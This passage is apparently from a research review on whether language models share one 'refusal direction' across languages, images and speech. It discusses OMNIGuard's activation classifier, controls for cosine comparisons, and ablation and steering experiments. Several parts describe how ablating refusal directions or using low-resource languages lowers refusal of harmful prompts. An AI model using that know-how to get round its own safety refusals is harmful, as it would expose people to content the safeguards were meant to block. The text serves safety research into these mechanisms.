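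A stricter control would give each English prompt and its Thai translation the same random label. The resulting vectors would be unrelated to harm, but they might still be nearly parallel, because English and Thai groups with the same label would contain the same requests and translations tend to have similar activations. The cosine between the real refusal directions would need to exceed the cosine between these vectors to show anything beyond shared meaning.

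Another control uses a real but unrelated concept, such as the difference between questions about cooking and questions about sport. If the cooking directions in English and Thai have a cosine of 0.8, then a cosine of 0.8 between the refusal directions shows only that the model represents many concepts similarly in both languages. In a steering test, ablating the cooking direction should leave refusal intact. The image shift could usefully be compared with the shift caused by adding an irrelevant paragraph of text instead of a picture. If the text shift also had a cosine of 0.35 with the refusal direction, the overlap would have little to do with images.

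Aziz and colleagues used a single direction as the random control for their classifier, which combined ten axes. Ten axes computed from shuffled labels would make a fairer comparison.

### OMNIGuard

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), published at EMNLP 2025 as *MULTIGUARD*, is the most ambitious test of decodability. Its classifier, OMNIGuard, detects harmful prompts from activations the model has already computed, so it is much faster than running a separate moderation model.

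To find layers where languages are most alike, the team averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence and computed a universality score, or U-Score:

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the activation for an English sentence, lᵢ the activation for its translation, and lⱼ the activation for the translation of a different sentence. If translations have an average cosine of 0.95 at one layer and unrelated sentences have 0.90, the layer scores 0.05. A layer with 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.40, so it is the better choice even though its translations are less similar. Unrelated sentences are a much better baseline than random vectors. For images and audio, the team replaced the translation pairs with pictures and their captions or recordings and their transcripts.

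They then trained a small neural network on activations from the layer with the highest score.

| Input | Model | Layer chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 natural languages | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 of 81 | 86.2% |
| 20 ciphers, such as base64 | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 of 81 | 73.1% |
| Images | Molmo-7B | 22 of 28 | 88.3% |
| Audio | LLaMA-Omni-8B | 21 of 32 | 93.1% |

The evidence for sharing is strongest across languages. The team translated 2,800 English examples into other languages and ciphers but trained on only about half of those languages and ciphers. On seven translated benchmarks, accuracy was 84.9% overall and 81.9% in the languages and ciphers left out of training. Accuracy also varied by layer. On four toxicity datasets, it averaged 64.4% at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer.

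The image and audio results don't test sharing in the same way. They come from separate classifiers on separate models, one trained on images with questions and the other on synthetic speech. The team did not train a classifier on text and then apply it to images or audio. The classifiers' high accuracy shows that harm can be decoded within each modality, but not that the modalities represent it alike.

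The averages also depend on the benchmarks. MultiJail, where OMNIGuard scored 93.8%, contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On the four toxicity datasets, which also include harmless text, OMNIGuard's accuracy ranged from 69% to 77%. All 517 harmless examples in its image training data came from a general test of visual ability, so it could have learned to recognise that test instead of harm.

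Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the same information as the classifier. The classifier has two hidden layers and learns from labelled examples, so it can combine activations in ways that the model's later layers don't. Verma and colleagues found a hint of this gap when they asked Llama-3.3-70B to classify the sentiment of film reviews in each language. In some languages where it did little better than guessing, OMNIGuard still detected harm fairly well. They didn't ablate these activations or add anything to them, so the results can't show whether refusal depends on them.

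Aziz and colleagues later retrained OMNIGuard on their own data and found that their simpler classifiers performed comparably or better, especially on Qwen. Most of the decodable information about harm therefore seems to lie along a few directions, at least for the prompts in PolyRefuse.

### Measurement choices behind the disagreements

The layer where languages or modalities are most alike may differ from the layer that controls refusal. In LLaMA-Omni-8B, built on Llama-3.1-8B, speech and transcripts were most alike at layer 21, but Aziz and colleagues found that ablation worked best at layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier at layer 21 could be detecting the result of a decision computed in earlier layers. The choice of tokens also matters. OMNIGuard averages over the whole prompt, while most refusal studies use the end of it. Ivanova's Bashkir direction aligned best with English several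 layers deeper than the layer she used, which suggests that using one fixed layer may also favour some languages.

Even at the same layer and token, the choice of zero point can reverse a result. For Swahili on Llama, Oppong and colleagues found that the raw activations had negative dot products with the English direction. After they subtracted the average activation for safe prompts, the cosine was 0.46, the highest in their study.

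Prompt selection also affects the direction. Wang's filter for unrefused prompts ties the direction more closely to refusal, and Aziz and colleagues didn't use it, so the two teams could get different results for the same language. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, the English vector's squared length on Qwen was 325 in the comparison with Swahili and 234 in the one with Twi, which suggests that the English prompts differed.

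Machine translation is a less convincing explanation for the overall gap in refusal. Aziz and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and scored how well the meaning survived. Harmful prompts scored 94.5 out of 100 in Sinhala and 90.3 in Thai, but Qwen refused only 41% of them in Sinhala and 82% in Thai. Translation may still weaken the signal somewhat by making some harmful prompts vaguer or milder, since they scored lower than harmless ones in all 22 languages other than English. Back-translation can also miss stilted wording that a native speaker would find hard to follow. The scores aren't comparable between studies, since Yoruba scored 72.4 in Wang's test and 91.8 in Aziz's.

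Aziz and colleagues also tested their method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. This gives a partial check on whether the results depend on machine translation. Steering raised refusal from 6.0% to 68.1% on Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% on Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% on Llama. The classifier missed about 5% of the prompts, but after steering, Qwen still left 27.9% unrefused and Llama 37.8%. The gap between decoding harm and refusing therefore isn't limited to machine-translated prompts.

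The choice of automatic judge can considerably change the measured size of an effect. Aziz and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments against labels from human annotators, who worked with machine translations of the replies. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3Guard made little difference to the measured refusal rate for harmful prompts, but in four low-resource languages it raised Qwen's measured refusal rate for harmless prompts by 12 percentage points. This cut the difference between the two rates from about 22 points to 11, so the model appeared much less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

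Yin and colleagues found an even larger disagreement between their list of refusal phrases and their judge model, which gave the same label to only 43% of replies. By both measures, subtracting the image shift still usually increased refusal and usually worked better than a random vector. The evidence that subtraction increases refusal is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much.

The models studied may also be unrepresentative. Aziz and colleagues note that larger models, or those that send each token through only some of their parts, may use different mechanisms. OMNIGuard's text results extend decodability to a 70-billion-parameter model but include no causal test. *ROK-FORTRESS* found almost no gap between languages in most of the newer models it tested, so the small open models may have a language gap that has largely disappeared from leading commercial models. Developers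 could check this without releasing weights by running the ablation tests on their own models and publishing the results.

### Experiments that could settle the disputes

For Bashkir, the system-prompt method used on the Dolphin models might produce enough refusals for a good measurement. Researchers could use the same system prompt in English and Bashkir and compute a direction for each language from equal numbers of refused prompts. They could then remove the system prompt and ablate each direction in both languages. If ablating the Bashkir direction stopped English refusals, the earlier failure came from poor measurement. If it stopped only Bashkir refusals, whether a refusal direction is shared would depend on the language.

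Researchers could test whether a model fails to recognise harm or fails to act on it by transferring part of the signal between translations. Suppose a harmful Amharic request scores 3 along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and its English translation scores 8. They would raise the Amharic score to 8 and let the model continue. If it then refused, the problem was that it had recognised the harm too weakly. If it refused only when they also copied the English refusal signal at the end of the template, the step from recognising harm to refusing had failed. They would repeat the procedure on closely matched harmless requests to check whether it had simply made the model more likely to refuse.

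The missing experiment for pictures is ablation. D'Incà and colleagues showed that adding a text direction makes models refuse harmful pictures, but Qwen3-VL already refused 62% of the HADES requests with neutral words. Ablating the text direction on those requests would show whether the model's own refusals of pictures depend on it. The control would be to ablate an unrelated visual concept, such as the difference between indoor and outdoor scenes.

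To settle the dispute over whether mixed inputs turn the refusal signal or shrink it, researchers need to test two corrections separately, one that only turns the signal and one that only lengthens it. If shrinking is the main problem, lengthening the signal should restore more refusals than turning it. Researchers should also repeat the blank-image test of Liu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, because splitting a request could weaken the signal even without a picture.

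The deciding test for speech is to subtract Lin and colleagues' harmful-to-safe vector instead of adding it, using a vector from shuffled labels as the control. If the model then refused harmful recordings but still answered safe ones, speech would yield a usable refusal direction after all.
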